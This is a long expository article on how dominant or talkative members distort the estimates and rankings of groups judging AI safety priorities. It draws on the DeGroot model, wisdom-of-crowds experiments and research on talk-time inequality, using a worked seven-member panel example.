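# Keeping dominant voices from distorting group judgments about AI safety priorities

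## Group judgments about AI safety and the problem of dominant voices

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or behaviour their makers never intended. There is no direct measurement for many of its central questions, such as which risks deserve money and attention first, whether a new model is safe enough to release, and what a safety standard should require. Institutions usually give these questions to groups because few people know enough about computer security, biology, machine learning and law to answer them alone.

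A group can make better judgments than its members would separately, but it can also end up repeating the opinion of whoever ranks highest or talks most. A dominant voice is a participant who influences the group's judgment more than their knowledge of the question warrants. Researchers have looked for ways to limit that influence since at least the 1950s. Most of their experiments did not involve AI, and many used students answering general-knowledge questions, so the findings apply to a panel on AI risk only by analogy.

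### Who makes the judgments, and what they produce

Workshops and expert panels ask researchers, officials and company staff to decide which risks or projects should come first. Some meet in person for a day, while others only answer questionnaires. Their results can influence funders and governments but are seldom binding.

In a risk review, an AI company judges the dangers of a model and decides what to do about them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, internal specialists draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the work similarly. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top management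 approves or rejects them. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

Standards committees write the technical documents that developers can follow to meet a requirement. In Europe the main committee for AI is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021 to draft standards supporting the EU's AI Act. Experts from industry, civil society and universities join it through their national standards bodies, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

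A dominant voice affects a group's numerical estimates differently from its rankings. Some groups produce estimates, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which collected probabilities of harm from 272 experts. A persuasive member can shift an estimate gradually, and anyone who kept the members' original figures can see how far it moved. Other groups produce rankings, as in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew a list of security priorities from interviews and a workshop. A member who gets one item moved up a ranking pushes others down, including items that nobody discussed.

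In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability, which calls for stronger safeguards. When a group votes on a yes-or-no question like this, one person who pressures a single colleague into switching sides can reverse a four-to-three decision but not a six-to-one decision.

The influence of dominant voices is hardest to inspect in an agreed text, such as a committee's standard. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 has asked national bodies to send comments that already reflect a national consensus, so a good deal of persuasion happens before the committee meets. Whoever writes the first draft also settles many points that no one later thinks to reopen. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) records that in October 2025, with the European work behind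 schedule, the boards of the two organisations asked for a small drafting group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still receive those drafts for final comments.

### What makes a voice dominant

In this invented example, a panel of seven people must advise on the release of a new model. One member is senior, and the others have worked for this person or may want to. Another talks for a large part of any meeting. Each of the remaining five knows something that the rest of the panel does not. One of the panel's tasks is to estimate what percentage of attack attempts will get past the model's safeguards.

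Whether someone is a dominant voice depends on how their influence compares with their knowledge of the question at hand, not on seniority or talkativeness alone. The answer can therefore change from one agenda item to the next. A senior researcher with ten years' experience of breaking into computer systems may deserve the largest say on the attack estimate but only an ordinary say on biological weapons.

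Suppose one of the five panel members ran the safeguard tests last month. This member explains that the filter fails whenever an attacker splits a request across several messages, and everyone else raises their estimate. The member's influence is very large but warranted, because the others could examine the fact and argument that changed their minds. A rough test for distinguishing such persuasion from dominance is whether the same point would have moved the panel if it had been made anonymously in writing. The test is flawed because a good track record is itself evidence, and people reasonably trust a proven expert on matters they cannot check. That trust becomes a problem when it extends to questions the track record does not cover.

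In *The Delphi Method*, a report on experiments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dalkey (1969) listed the influence of dominant individuals and the group's pressure towards conformity as separate faults of face-to-face discussion. He observed that the person who talks most sways the group heavily, although talking has very little to do with knowing. On conformity, he cited the psychologist Solomon Asch, whose experiments showed people giving plainly wrong answers after everyone else in the room had given them. A chair who gives all seven members equal time may restrain the talkative one without helping a lone dissenter facing six colleagues who agree. The two faults can also reinforce each other. If the senior member speaks first and four others go along, the last two face a majority that formed around one person's view.

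Formal authority is the right to decide. Anthropic's rules give it to the two officers who approve a risk report, and everybody knows they are responsible for the outcome. An executive who reads a panel's advice and then overrules it has not distorted the panel's judgment, even if the decision is bad. The specialists distort it earlier if they guess what the executive wants to hear and adjust their draft to match. The executive then mistakes their own opinion for independent support.

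Group size also matters. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group discussion as interactive dialogue or as serial monologue*, found that members of five-person groups were swayed most by the people they exchanged remarks with, while those in ten-person groups were swayed most by the dominant speaker. A panel of seven falls between those sizes, so the experiments don't show which pattern it would follow.

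### Why independent judgments are worth having

An independent judgment is one that its author records before hearing what the others think. Some of its value requires no assumptions. Dalkey pointed out that the error of a group's mean can never exceed the average error of its members, and that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the members' answers. So if nobody can tell which expert is best, taking the mean or median is at least as good a bet as picking one expert at random. In the RAND data from students answering almanac-type questions, the median's error kept falling as the groups grew to 29 people.

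How much a panel gains depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Let each member's estimate miss the truth by a typical amount σ (the standard deviation of the errors), and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical. The sum of N errors has a variance made up of N terms of σ² and N(N−1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of members. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

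σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

Suppose the panel has N = 7 members and σ = 20 percentage points, so that one member alone would typically be off by 20 points. If the members' errors are unrelated, the variance of their average is 400/7, or about 57, and its typical error is the square root of that, about 7.6 points. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 400 × (0.5 + 0.5/7), or about 229, and the typical error is about 15.1 points. Half-shared errors therefore remove most of the benefit of averaging seven judgments. Adding members restores little of it. At ρ = 0.5, a panel of 28 still has a typical error of about 14.4 points, and no panel of any size gets below 14.1.

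Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of committees and other selection procedures, expresses the same loss as the number of independent members who would remove as much bias as the committee does. For k members whose biases correlate at ρ, that number is k/[1+(k−1)ρ], so seven people at ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.75 independent members. In one of Arbuzov's examples, twelve evaluators have such similar training that their biases correlate at 0.9, and together they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent members. Averaging still reduces the random variation in their judgments to 0.29 of a single member's, so the committee gives consistent answers that are almost as biased as one person's.

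The formula leaves out any error that all members share in full. If all seven read the same reassuring test report and estimate 10 points too low, their average will also be 10 points too low. According to *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), people's estimates tend to form lopsided distributions, which is strong evidence of bias, so individual errors cancelling out cannot be the general explanation of why crowds do well. The model in *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) allows for both bias and correlation in members' judgments.

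Recording judgments separately keeps the meeting from adding to the correlation between members' errors, but it does not guarantee unrelated errors, since people from the same laboratory can err in the same direction without talking to each other. If the senior member announces a figure and the others shift towards it, they take on part of the senior member's error. This is hard for the panel to notice because the answers move closer together while their average tends to become less accurate. Suppose each member's own error stays at 20 points while the correlation, ρ, rises from 0 to 0.5. The typical spread of the seven answers around their average shrinks from 20 points to about 14, while the typical error of that average doubles. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in its review of earlier laboratory research, notes that social influence makes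 people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

Discussion is still useful, because the member who ran the tests can correct six wrong estimates only by telling the others about the flaw. The argument for independence is that members should write down their estimates before they start talking.

### Accuracy, a fair hearing and acceptance

Accuracy is the easiest aim of a group process to study, but groups may have others. Dalkey limited his conclusions to accuracy and noted that committees also pass on information, coordinate action, spread responsibility and make policy. For groups that deal with AI safety, two further aims matter a great deal. One is a fair hearing, in which each member can explain their reasons to the others and get a considered response. The other is acceptance, which means that the people who must live with the result are willing to act on it.

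A method can meet one of these aims and fail another. The median of seven sealed estimates may be quite accurate and still leave the tester with no chance to explain the flaw. A meeting can give everyone ten minutes to speak and still arrive at a badly wrong number. A panel that quickly adopts its senior member's view may be content with the result, but people who were not in the room may not be. Acceptance matters most for a standards committee, because its text is of little use if companies will not apply it. Accuracy should matter more in a risk review, because a mistaken judgment can put a dangerous model into use. An experiment that measures only error therefore does not show whether a method leaves people feeling heard or willing to carry out the group's decision.

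### Ranking without an answer key

Measuring accuracy also requires a fact to compare judgments with. If a panel estimates the percentage of attacks that get past a safeguard, a later test can show who came closest. A ranking of AI safety priorities is only partly factual. To rank one risk above another, a panel must judge how likely each harm is, how large it would be and how much a given effort would reduce it. These are factual questions, even if the answers are uncertain. The panel must also judge how bad the harms are compared with one another, which depends on what people value.

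Experts' rankings of AI risks can reflect value judgments as well as forecasts. The top level of the severity scale in Saeri and colleagues' study covers more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, and civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. The team warns that these may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in, for example, might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. Two experts with identical forecasts could therefore produce different rankings without either making an error. Rankings also depend on the criterion used. In Gekker and colleagues' exercise, a shared hub of AI security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

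Even the factual parts of these judgments take a long time to check. By the end of 2030, it will be clear whether some of the harms that experts forecast for 2025 to 2030 have happened. But neither outcome would prove a 15% forecast wrong, and it takes many such forecasts to judge whether a person's probabilities deserve trust. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

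Dalkey reported the prevailing opinion that the value parts cannot be true or accurate in any clear sense, but he thought some indirect checks were possible. If a group is really estimating something, its members' answers should not be scattered at random, they should converge once members see one another's answers, and two similar groups should reach similar results. Checking for convergence is of little help against a dominant voice, which also makes answers converge. Comparing separate groups is more informative, because a talkative person in one group cannot influence the other.

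NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent the same submissions to two independently staffed committees. According to Arbuzov, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. These committees were choosing papers, not ranking risks, but a single panel's list of AI safety priorities may also depend a good deal on who happened to sit on it, and nobody can tell how much without a second panel.

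The lack of known correct answers also makes it harder to define a dominant voice. On a factual question, greater knowledge can justify greater influence. But expertise in machine learning doesn't justify greater influence over how to weigh deaths against the loss of democratic government. That requires some other basis, such as a public mandate. When the talkative member of the panel insists that election manipulation should rank above biological weapons, the others cannot tell whether this is a forecast or a preference. The panel can find out by asking every member to estimate how likely and how large each harm is, and then to say separately how much each kind of harm should count.

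## Influence out of proportion to knowledge

Suppose the seven panel members each estimate, before they meet, the share of attacks that will get past the safeguards. Their estimates are 10, 20, 20, 25, 35, 45 and 55%, with a mean of 30%. A later test puts the true figure at 40%, so the mean is 10 points too low. When the members meet to discuss their estimates, one member's view comes to count for more than the others'.

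### The DeGroot model

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a simple model of such a conversation in 1974. Each member starts with an estimate of their own. In every round, all of them replace their current estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, including their own. Member i's new estimate is

new x_i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_iN·x_N

where w_ij is the weight member i places on member j's view. Each member's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. Someone who ignores a colleague gives that colleague a weight of zero, and someone who never budges puts a weight of 1 on their own view.

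Repeated averaging usually brings everyone to the same number, which is the mean of the first estimates weighted by the members' influence weights. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give two conditions that together guarantee this agreement. Every member's view must be able to reach every other member, directly or through others, and the group must not get stuck in a cycle. For example, two people who each copied the other's estimate would swap estimates forever.

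A small case shows where an influence weight comes from. Let each of six members give a weight of a to the dominant member's view and the remaining 1 − a to the average of the six. Let the dominant member give a weight of b to that average and keep 1 − b for their own view. After one round the six agree with one another, so there are only two numbers to follow, the dominant member's estimate d and the average m of the other six:

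new d = (1 − b)·d + b·m

new m = a·d + (1 − a)·m

Multiplying the first line by a and the second by b, then adding them, gives a·d + b·m, the same value as before the round. Because this sum never changes, the two sides must meet at (a·H + b·L)/(a + b), where H is the dominant member's first estimate and L is the mean of the other six members' first estimates. The dominant member's influence weight, C, is therefore a/(a + b).

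If a and b are both 0.2, C is 0.5. One person out of seven then has half the influence on the final judgment, even though they give the group's view as much weight as each colleague gives theirs. Suppose this person starts at 10 and the other six start with an average of 33.3. The two positions are 14.7 and 28.7 after one round, 17.5 and 25.9 after two, and eventually converge at 21.7. If the dominant member becomes more stubborn, so that b falls to 0.05, C rises to 0.8 without anyone else giving their view more weight. A person can therefore dominate by holding to their own view as well as by persuading others.

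### One dominant member in a panel of seven

Whatever produces the influence weight, the group's result is

result = C·H + (1 − C)·L

The group's estimate is the plain mean of all seven members' estimates when C is 1/7, and the dominant member's own estimate when C is 1. The table gives the result for each member who might dominate the panel.

| Dominant member's estimate (H) | Mean of the other six (L) | Result at C = 0.5 | Error at C = 0.5 | Error at C = 1 |
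|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 20 (two members) | 31.7 | 25.8 | 14.2 | 20 |
| 25 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 12.1 | 15 |
| 35 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 7.9 | 5 |
| 45 | 27.5 | 36.3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 55 | 25.8 | 40.4 | 0.4 | 15 |

The plain mean misses the truth by 10 points. If the member at 10 has half the say, the error nearly doubles. If the member at 55 has half the say, the group lands almost exactly on the truth, although this member's own estimate was 15 points off, worse than the plain mean. The group was too low, and this member happened to pull it up by the right amount. If the same member has more influence, the group overshoots 40. Once C passes about 0.83, the group is further from the truth than the plain mean was, and at C = 1 it settles on 55.

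At C = 0.5, the group's result is closer to the truth than the plain mean if the dominant member is the one at 35, 45 or 55. These three of the seven members have estimates on the same side of the mean as the truth. The working paper *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2021) uses the proportion of such members, φ, to predict whether a discussion will help. Here φ is 3/7, and if each member is equally likely to be dominant, the chance that dominance improves the result is also 3/7, or 43%.

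This rule of thumb leaves out overshooting. At C = 1, only the members at 35 and 45 improve the result, so the true chance falls to 2/7. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát argue that real groups rarely reach that point, because people usually move only part of the way towards an influential colleague. The rule is also hard to use in practice, because φ depends on the answer the group is looking for and so nobody can calculate it during the meeting.

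### Putting one person at the centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, built dominance into an experiment. They recruited 1,360 people online and paid them for accurate estimates of quantities such as the calories in a meal, the pennies in a bowl or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants first answered alone. They then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their own, and repeated this step once.

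Some participants joined "star" networks of 40 people, in which one randomly chosen person was at the centre and the other 39 saw only that person's answer. Others joined equal networks, also of 40, in which everyone saw the average of four people's answers. Control groups revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

Across all questions, the star networks did not reliably improve or worsen. The outcome depended on the first estimate of the person at the centre. Becker (2018), in a dissertation also titled *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports that the error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The further the estimate was from the mean, the further the mean moved in that direction, with a correlation of 0.92. Because the central person was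 randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the position itself caused the movement.

The person at the centre began on the truth side in 30 of 57 cases, or about half. Centola said in Penn Engineering's *Penn Study* that opinion leaders were, on average, more likely to lead a group astray than to improve it, but 30 of 57 fits an even split better. The average error of the people at the centre fell by about a fifth. They saw the average of 39 other answers, while everyone else saw only theirs. An executive who hears from a whole panel may likewise become better informed even if the panel's own estimate doesn't improve.

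The equal networks did better. The error of their mean estimate fell by 10%, with an improvement in 12 of 13 groups, while the control groups' mean did not change significantly. Becker, Brackbill and Centola attributed the gain to people with more accurate first answers revising them less, a pattern that held after the team allowed for how far each person's answer was from their neighbours'. Revising less gave these people more influence, so dominance in the sense of unequal influence was present here too, but it tended to favour the better-informed members.

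The experiment also tested DeGroot's averaging rule. More than 80% of revisions fell somewhere between a person's previous answer and the average they had seen. Most of the rest moved away from that average or went past it. The model assumes constant weights, but among people who followed the rule, the average weight on their own view rose from 0.63 in the first revision to 0.74 in the second, so later rounds mattered less than the model assumes. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, found that a weighted geometric mean, which averages ratios instead of differences, describes how people combine estimates. DeGroot's model is a useful approximation to how opinions move, but its exact figures for the panel are less reliable than their direction.

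### Chat compared with an exchange of numbers

Nobody is assigned a central role in an ordinary meeting, but some people can gain one by talking more or arguing better. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20. Each person answered one question, such as what a Picasso sold for at auction, how much a crowdfunding campaign raised or how many shootings Chicago had in a year.

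Everyone had one minute to make an estimate alone. Half the groups then chatted by text for three minutes and gave a final answer. Members of the other groups saw only a list of one another's estimates and the average, and revised four times, as in a simplified version of the Delphi method. Ten groups answered each of the ten questions in each format, giving 100 chat trials and 100 numbers-only trials. A trial counted as an improvement if the group's mean estimate was closer to the truth after communication than before.

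The team chose questions to produce a wide range of φ. They also reanalysed four earlier experiments, one with chat and three with numbers only. The results below are the percentage of trials that improved.

| | φ above one half | φ below one half |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, new experiment | 69% | 40% |
| Chat, earlier experiment | 66% | 36% |
| Numbers only, new experiment | 49% | 44% |
| Numbers only, earlier experiments | 63% | 58% |

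Chat therefore improved 66–69% of trials when most members started on the truth side of the mean, but only 36–40% when most started on the other side. Across all questions, chat improved 54% of the new trials, which is indistinguishable from chance. Researchers would conclude that discussion helps or harms depending on whether the questions they picked happened to have a high or low φ. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát offer this as the reason decades of experiments disagreed.

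They then identified the person who had sent the most messages in each chat. Groups were significantly more likely to improve when that person's first estimate was on the truth side. Talkativeness was barely correlated with accuracy (−0.01 in the earlier data and 0.05 in the new data).

Not all the statistical evidence is strong. The difference between high and low φ is clear for chat in both sets of data. But when φ was above one half, the advantage of chat over numbers in the new experiment just missed the usual threshold of P ≤ 0.05 (P = 0.06, where P is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance). When φ was below one half, the advantage of numbers over chat in the new data could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.82).

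A regression on the exact value of φ also weakens the claim that φ matters mainly for chat, because φ predicted improvement for numbers-only groups too. Its estimated effect for those groups was a little smaller than for chat in the new data, a difference within the new experiment's uncertainty, and a little larger in the earlier data. The evidence that φ predicts the outcome of a chat is stronger than the evidence that it matters much less for an exchange of numbers.

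The evidence for the proposed mechanism was weaker still. If unequal influence is what makes φ matter, φ should matter most in chats with high talk-time inequality, which the team measured with the Gini coefficient of messages sent. The data leaned the expected way, but not convincingly (P of about 0.3 in both sets). An earlier version of the analysis had produced a significant result in the older data, but it left out people who sent no messages. The result was no longer significant when the team included them.

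### The argument that dominance distorts judgment

These experiments support an argument against letting a group simply talk its way to an estimate:

1. Open discussion gives some members far more influence than others.
2. Influential members are barely more accurate than the rest.
3. The group's result therefore follows the view of a nearly arbitrary member.

Pilgrim and Becker show that under DeGroot's model, the change in a group's mean is the product of the spread of the first estimates, the inequality of influence, and the correlation between influence and estimates. The mean therefore moves only if influence is unequal and correlated with the estimates. When the member at 55 has half the influence, the spread is 14.6 points, the inequality (the standard deviation of the influence weights divided by their mean) is 1.02 and the correlation is 0.70, so the mean rises by about 10.4 points,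 from 30 to 40.4.

Some people plausibly gain much more influence than others in open discussion, but this is hard to prove from chat logs. Message counts measure how much people talk, and a quiet person with one good argument may have more influence than a talkative one. The finding about the most talkative member has another weakness. When most members are on the truth side, the most talkative person probably is too, and the group may improve because the majority persuades the minority. The published comparison did not hold φ fixed, so it cannot separate a talkative person's influence from the majority's. The star networks do show that a person in a central position can move a group, but the experimenters assigned that position. Fay and colleagues found that ten-person groups follow a dominant speaker more than five-person groups do, which suggests that group size affects how readily a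 central person emerges without being assigned.

The evidence that influence tracks accuracy poorly comes from questions on which hardly anybody was an expert. In the star-network study, people's errors on one kind of question, such as counting pennies, barely correlated with their errors on another, such as guessing calories (the average correlations were 0.03 to 0.04). If nobody has lasting skill at such questions, talkative people cannot have it either. But a senior researcher who breaks into computer systems for a living probably does have lasting skill at judging attack rates.

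A senior member must be considerably more accurate than their colleagues to deserve half the say in a group judgment. How much more accurate depends on everyone's errors. Suppose six colleagues each have a typical error of 20 points, nobody is biased and all seven people's errors are unrelated. Giving the senior member half the say instead of one seventh, with the colleagues sharing the rest equally, makes the result more accurate only if the senior member's typical error is below about 12 points. Half is the ideal weight when that error is about 8 points.

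The answer changes if the colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5 and the senior member's errors are unrelated to theirs, giving the senior member half the weight improves the group's estimate even when that member's typical error is 22 points. An independent view can deserve extra weight without being more accurate. A senior member who trained the other six is unlikely to have a view independent of theirs.

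Behavioral Scientist's *Research Lead* (2021) summarises a study by Silver, Mellers and Tetlock in which people estimated things like national populations and the dates of historical events, rated their confidence, and then discussed the questions. Groups did better after the discussion when the confident members were the accurate ones, but individual estimates got worse when the most confident members were the least accurate. Silver and colleagues suggest that groups generally take confidence as a sign of knowledge, so the result depends on whether the confident members are knowledgeable. A panel has little way of knowing this unless it has tested its members' accuracy on similar questions.

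A second objection is that laboratory groups consist of strangers, while colleagues have had years to learn whose judgment to trust. In *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018) simulated three-person groups working through 100 estimation tasks. Members adjusted the weight they gave each colleague according to how well that colleague had done. In groups with a mix of good and bad estimators, members eventually learned to follow the good ones, and discussion then beat a plain average of their estimates. When members were equally skilled, the plain average remained better.

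The simulated members learned the true answer right after each discussion. An AI company's staff may get that kind of feedback on attack rates within weeks, but they may never get it on the probability of a catastrophe. Even with perfect feedback, reputations can be misleading. Simulated members who spoke late had already absorbed what others said, so their first public estimate looked better than their private one had been, and over time they gained influence they had not earned. Within any single discussion, though, the first speaker had more influence than those who spoke late.

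Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát point out that influence may be more concentrated in real organisations than in their chats, where participants were anonymous strangers and so rank and office norms played no part. Neither these experiments nor Moussaïd and colleagues' simulations show whether the benefit of coworkers knowing one another better outweighs the harm of their deferring more.

A third objection is that DeGroot's model leaves out reasons and treats a colleague's view as a weighted number. The panel member who ran the safeguard tests can offer something more useful than a number, and Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát accept that conversation may be worth its risks when one person holds valuable information. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) gives some support to this. Groups of language models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar, and models that discussed the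 question were more accurate than models that only saw one another's numbers, which matches earlier results with people. The advantage was modest in a group-by-group comparison, and it may not carry over to panel members, who, unlike the models, have careers to protect.

### When a dominant member helps

If influence is unrelated to accuracy, any of the seven members could dominate. With C = 0.5, the panel's estimate could then fall anywhere from 21.7 to 40.4, depending on who does. The average over all seven possibilities is still 30, the plain mean, so dominance by a random member does not bias the panel in one direction, but it does increase the average squared error. The plain mean has a squared error of 100. The average over the seven possible dominant members is 137 at C = 0.5 and 314 at C = 1, where the panel is in effect adopting the answer of one member picked at random.

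Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found that concentrated influence can nevertheless beat equal influence quite often. Their paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, is the published study on which the φ rule builds. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 687 group estimates. Groups with equal influence had smaller errors when the first estimates followed a roughly symmetrical bell curve, but groups with concentrated influence did better when a few estimates were far higher than the rest. The second pattern is common when people estimate quantities with no upper limit, such as the cost of an incident.

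Suppose the seven panel members estimate the damage from a cyberattack at 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60 million dollars, and the true figure is 4 million. The estimate of 60 million raises the mean to 11 million, an error of 7 million. Six of the seven members are on the truth side of the mean, so φ is 6/7, and giving any one of those six half the weight brings the result closer to the truth. Giving half the weight to the member at 60 million moves the result to 31.4 million. If each member were equally likely to dominate, dominance would help six times out of seven, but the average squared error would more than double because the seventh error is so large. The median of the original estimates is 3 million, which is closer to the truth than any of these results and doesn't depend on who dominates.

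One person's influence on a group can also leave its members with more accurate estimates than they made alone. Pilgrim and Becker pooled six experiments with 2,236 trials, including the chats that Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát ran. They found that members' estimates became more similar in 90% of trials, and that people who revised their answers after an open discussion were likely to improve even when the group's mean got worse. The seven attack estimates show how this can happen. The members' squared errors average 314 at the start. If one of the members who estimated 20 has half the influence and everybody settles on 25.8, the squared error of the group's estimate doubles from 100 to 201, but each member's squared error is now also 201, well below the initial average. Most members would be right to feel that they had learned something, and they would have no reason to suspect that the mean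 of their initial estimates was more accurate.

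## Talk time and accuracy

Talk time has become a common stand-in for dominance because it is easy to measure during a meeting, while influence weights can't be observed directly. A chair or a piece of software can also change it on the spot. Changing it improves a panel's judgments only if groups that share the talking more evenly reach better answers. The best-known evidence that they do probably comes from a few dozen groups, and independent researchers have had trouble replicating the result.

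### Measuring who talks

Suppose the seven panel members take a total of 60 turns in a short discussion of the attack estimate. The talkative member takes 24 turns, the senior member takes 12, and the other five take 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2. The average is about 8.6 turns.

The standard deviation measures how far the members' counts typically lie from that average. Squaring the seven differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives 7.0 turns.

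The Gini coefficient is the average gap between members' turn counts, divided by twice the average count. The average gap here is 7.1 turns, including comparisons of each member with themselves, which gives a coefficient of 0.41. In a small group the coefficient cannot reach 1. If one of seven people took every turn, it would be 6/7, or 0.86.

The effective number of speakers is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each member's share of the turns. Here the squares add up to 0.238, so the effective number is 4.2. The discussion is as concentrated as one in which 4.2 people took equal numbers of turns.

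| Measure | This panel | Everyone takes equal turns | One person takes every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of turns | 7.0 | 0 | 21.0 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Effective number of speakers | 4.2 | 7 | 1 |

A drawback of the standard deviation is that it grows with the length of the discussion. If the panel talks for twice as long and everyone keeps the same share, the standard deviation doubles to 14 turns, while the other two measures don't change. For N people, the effective number is N/(1 + r²), where r is the ratio of the standard deviation to the average.

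All three measures can be calculated from either minutes or turns, and the choice can change the result. For example, a chair who says little more than "thank you, who's next?" takes many turns but hardly any time.

Zhu, Mysore and Sarrafzadeh (2026), in *Collaboration Signatures*, analysed transcripts of 45,426 online meetings held at one multinational technology company between August and December 2025. The median meeting had four speakers, but the median effective number of speakers, based on speaking time, was 2.6. Four people who spoke for 55, 25, 15 and 5% of the time would produce that figure. Unequal talk is therefore normal, at least in this company, and is not necessarily a problem when a panel finds it in its own meetings. Comparing raw figures between meetings of different sizes also requires care, because headcount and duration alone explained 31% of the variation in how unequal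 the talk was.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish unequal airtime from a centralised floor, in which the conversation keeps passing through one person. In 37% of meetings, one of these measures was above the median and the other was below it. They compare two series of meetings closely. In one, people took short, overlapping turns and one participant spoke between most of them. In the other, a few people gave long speeches but nobody acted as the hub. A Gini coefficient of talk time would detect the long speeches in the second series but could easily miss the hub in the first.

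### What unequal talk should cost

A rough calculation shows how large an effect to expect. Assume that each panel member's influence weight equals their share of the talk, and that talkative members are no more accurate than quiet ones, which fits the near-zero link that Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát found in their chats. The variance of the group's estimate is then the formula for a plain average with the effective number of speakers, E, in place of the number of members:

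σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/E)

With a typical individual error of 20 points and unrelated errors, seven equal speakers would miss by about 7.6 points and 4.2 effective speakers by about 9.8, a noticeable loss of accuracy. But if the members' errors correlate at 0.5, the figures are 15.1 and 15.7. The panel already had few independent views in that case, so hearing less from some members adds little error.

Talk time is only a crude measure of influence, but the calculation suggests that unequal talk would often make a group's numerical estimates modestly less accurate. An experiment with thirty or forty groups could easily miss an effect of that size. The loss of accuracy would be larger if a quiet member knew a decisive fact, such as the flaw in the safeguards, and never got to mention it.

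### Talking and being taken for a leader

Talk time may also affect a person's reputation. The "babble hypothesis" holds that how much people say, more than the quality of what they say, leads others to see them as leaders. MacLaren and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 256 students in 33 groups. Each group played a military or business simulation game on a computer, and members then named who had emerged as leaders. Those who had spoken longer got more nominations, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, personality and gender.

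That result concerns who looks like a leader, and the experiment did not show whether the nominated people had better or worse ideas about the game. Intelligence tests and personality questionnaires do not measure what someone knows about the task, and people who understand a task may talk more because they have more to say. The finding is still a reason for concern for a panel that meets repeatedly, because a member who talks a lot in the first meeting may gain a standing that the others then treat as evidence of expertise.

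### Do equal turns make groups smarter?

The claim that groups do better when members share talk time more equally comes mainly from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They tested whether groups have something like general intelligence, so that a group that does well on one task tends to do well on others. They put 699 people into 192 groups. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations, then played checkers against a computer. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

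In both studies a single statistical factor, called *c*, accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in scores across the tasks. It also predicted how well groups did on the final task (r = 0.52 in the first study). Members' average intelligence was only weakly related to *c* (r = 0.15). Groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes tended to score higher on *c* (r = 0.26), and so did groups with more women (r = 0.23).

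The strongest correlation was with turn-taking. Groups whose members varied more in their number of turns had a lower *c* (r = −0.41, P = 0.01). But the team counted turns with electronic badges, which only "a subset of the groups" wore, and the article doesn't report the size of that subset. A correlation of this size produces that P-value in a sample of roughly 40 groups, so the evidence about talk comes from far fewer than 192 groups. With 40 groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.11 to −0.64, so the true correlation could be slight or very strong.

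When Woolley and colleagues put emotion-reading, variance in speaking turns and the share of women into one regression, the three had similar predictive power but only emotion-reading was statistically significant. The study observed how people talked and did not assign some groups to talk more equally, so equal turns could be a by-product of having considerate members. They could also be a by-product of competence, since a group that finds a task easy may have less reason to let one person take over. A high *c* is also not the same as an accurate judgment about an uncertain quantity, because the tasks used to measure it included typing a text together and planning a shopping trip.

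### Attempts to repeat the finding

*g versus c*, a later review of 14 studies with 1,359 groups, found that every attempt by Woolley and affiliated researchers to reproduce the *c* factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed in part or completely. Only 7 of the 19 samples came from independent researchers. The difference could come from the tasks, which the affiliated teams tended to share, or from how researchers handled their data.

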